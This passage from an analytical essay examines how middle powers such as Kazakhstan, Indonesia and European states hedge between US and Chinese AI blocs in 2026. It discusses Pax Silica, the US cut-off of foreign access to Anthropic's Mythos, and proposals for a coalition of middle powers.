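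The United States and Kazakhstan each have something to lose from a break. The United States controls the export licences that Kazakhstan's data centres need, and could use them to put pressure on Kazakhstan whether or not it belongs to Pax Silica. But the United States also wants Kazakh minerals, and had sought them before Pax Silica existed. Expelling Kazakhstan might push those minerals towards China, the opposite of what the group is for. Like most other members, Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, so the missing signature is not evidence that it was being punished.

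An ultimatum can also make hedging more attractive. In the earlier example of a middle power's choice, suppose exclusion from the leader's club reduces the value of hedging by 1 a year. If the country sees a 30% chance of coercion, it does better to give in and rely on the leader. But the ultimatum is itself a form of pressure. If the ultimatum raises the country's estimate to 50%, hedging is worth 5.5 and relying on the leader is worth 5, so the country keeps hedging.

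Indonesia is hedging less visibly. Its coordinating minister for economic affairs signed the WAICO agreement, and it has stayed out of Pax Silica. But it has large reserves of nickel and silica sand, and appears to have separate arrangements with American organisations. It also buys from China. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* lists Indonesia among the markets where Huawei has been building relationships by offering governments an affordable package of data centres, chips, software and training.

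Indonesia gets much of what Kazakhstan wants without making Washington a promise it could be accused of breaking. But it has no seat in Pax Silica's working groups, and would be at a disadvantage if they later decide who receives investment or faster shipping. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) argues that Southeast Asian countries can draw on both sides to a surprising degree. Only two of them, Singapore and the Philippines, have joined Pax Silica.

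### Who gets the best models?

American allies have less reason than Indonesia to fear exclusion from Pax Silica, but in June 2026 they found that their access to the best models was not guaranteed. At first only selected organisations could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Banks and ministries with access could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers did, so those without it had a practical reason to want it.

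Anthropic then opened Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign users from both Mythos and Fable, a more limited public version. The government also stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, but later lifted both restrictions. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, give this account in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). They conclude that many countries can use the best AI only for as long as Washington allows it.

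The cut-off strengthened calls for digital sovereignty, meaning AI infrastructure under a country's own control. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the EU stressed the importance of digital sovereignty after the decision. A senior UAE official, in Washington for the Pax Silica summit, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" by working with trusted partners. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, dismissed digital sovereignty as "backward and counterproductive".

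Trust in Washington evidently suffered, but not enough to keep allies away. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, in the same month as the cut-off, and Italy joined in July. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) gives secure chip supplies and new opportunities for European business as reasons for signing. European governments seem to be hedging within the alliance, having concluded that they needed American technology but should also prepare to lose it.

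*Capability club*, a proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), says that the United States has already used its technological dominance to demand British concessions on trade and regulation.

The harm from a cut-off depends on the alternatives. A country without Mythos could fall back on Chinese open-weight models, which are roughly half a year behind in cyber skill. That lag may be acceptable for office work but not for defending a power grid against attackers who have the newest tools. Winter-Levy and his colleagues expect that allies may lobby for tiered access if restrictions return, with their government agencies among the first to benefit.

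### A coalition of middle powers

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used his speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos to urge middle powers to work together against coercion by the great powers. ECFR applied the idea to AI a few weeks later. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the EU bring together countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The members would do three things:

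- Pay jointly for research into new approaches to AI, since copying the leaders' methods would probably cost too much.
- Share computing power and data. The EU would open its planned supercomputing centres to partners, who would contribute money and give Europeans access to their own centres.
- Offer the results to developing countries, which now often have to choose between American and Chinese products.

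ECFR suggests leaving regulation until later, because countries such as Japan and India prefer light rules. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also argues that middle powers should cooperate, since none can match the United States or China alone but together they can preserve a meaningful choice.

Winter-Levy and his colleagues are less sure that one strategy suits everyone. They think the right choice depends on how fast AI progresses and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They combine these two variables into four scenarios.

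| | Large frontier premium | Small frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Chokepoint World | Transform or Die |
| Slow progress | Tiered Access | Adopt for Advantage |

In Chokepoint World, American companies stop rivals from distilling their models, the gap with China widens quickly, and Washington has the means and motive to restrict access. A middle power's best protection may then be something the United States needs from it. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the most advanced models offer only a small advantage over cheaper ones, a cut-off matters much less, and a country would probably gain more by using cheap models well than by training an expensive one.

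Winter-Levy and his colleagues say such bargaining power is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful when AI threatens middle powers most. They recommend keeping options open when the right choice is unclear. This is sound advice for a country that has a chokepoint, but most countries don't, and building one can take decades. Taiwan, for example, had begun investing in chips by the early 1980s.

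A joint AI programme would face three large obstacles. The first is computing power. According to ECFR, the United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, while the rest of the world released 13.

Money is also short. The EU plans to invest €20 billion in a few supercomputing centres with up to about 100,000 advanced chips each, roughly as many as Firebird plans for its one site in Kazakhstan. Governments would also have to keep paying, because a model soon falls behind newer ones.

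The third obstacle is dependence on American companies, which design most of the best AI chips. A European centre full of Nvidia chips would keep working after a quarrel with Washington, but Europe might not be able to expand it. Kazakhstan's wait for an export licence shows how directly the US government can control such a project.

The proposed members have also been moving closer to Washington. All the partners ECFR named except Canada had joined Pax Silica by the summer of 2026, and Australia, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea later signed the San Francisco Declaration. The proposed members could still form their own club, but if it shared computing power and promoted its own models, American officials might see it as one of the "duplicative initiatives" in their draft letter, which did not mention China by name.

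In November 2025, France and Germany announced a joint initiative to fund AI breakthroughs, with the support of 30 leading researchers. The initiative is a start, but it falls far short of a coalition that could train a model as good as the best American ones.

### Capability or conduct?

So far, some countries seem to be siding with the United States and others hedging. Most countries that already relied on American protection have joined the American bloc. Countries that depend less on it, such as Kazakhstan and Indonesia, deal with both the United States and China. WAICO gives China a platform, but it is a weak example of balancing because it does not require its members to oppose the United States.

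European talk of digital sovereignty grew louder after Washington cut off foreign users, not when Anthropic first announced how capable its model was. The comparison with sea powers explains this fairly well, since they provoked opposition when they interfered with other countries' trade.

Signatures are weak evidence of what states would do under pressure, because signing a non-binding declaration has few consequences. If Washington made countries leave WAICO to stay in Pax Silica, staying would be stronger evidence of their loyalty, but also riskier for them. Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist, asked whether governments would want to bet on Trump policies that might not last (Bremmer (2026), in *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?*).

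Governments seem to be responding more to American and Chinese conduct than to what the newest models can do. China proposed WAICO, and the United States launched Pax Silica, months before Mythos Preview widened the American lead in April 2026. The Hungarian Institute of International Affairs' *Pax Silica* traces the American group to the Clean Network, a 2020 programme to organise trusted partners against Chinese technology companies. China also used mineral exports as a weapon in its tariff dispute with Trump, which gave importing countries another reason to look for safer suppliers.

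Bloc membership also follows older ties. Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea were American allies long before the AI race, and Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela had been in disputes with the United States for years. Kazakhstan hedged between great powers in its general foreign policy before it did so in AI, as the Belfer Center's *Kazakhstan* describes.

Capability still matters, because it determines how much access is worth. RUSI's commentary gives the rapid improvement of leading models as one of two reasons for Kazakhstan's interest in AI, alongside its need to rely less on oil. Allies would hardly have minded losing Mythos if it had been an ordinary chatbot. It is hard to tell from the events of 2026 whether allies were reacting to the jump in American capability or to the cut-off, since the two came within about two months of each other. If the United States gained a large new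 lead while keeping its models open to allies, and those allies still began to build alternatives or move closer to China, that would be good evidence that they feared the capability itself.
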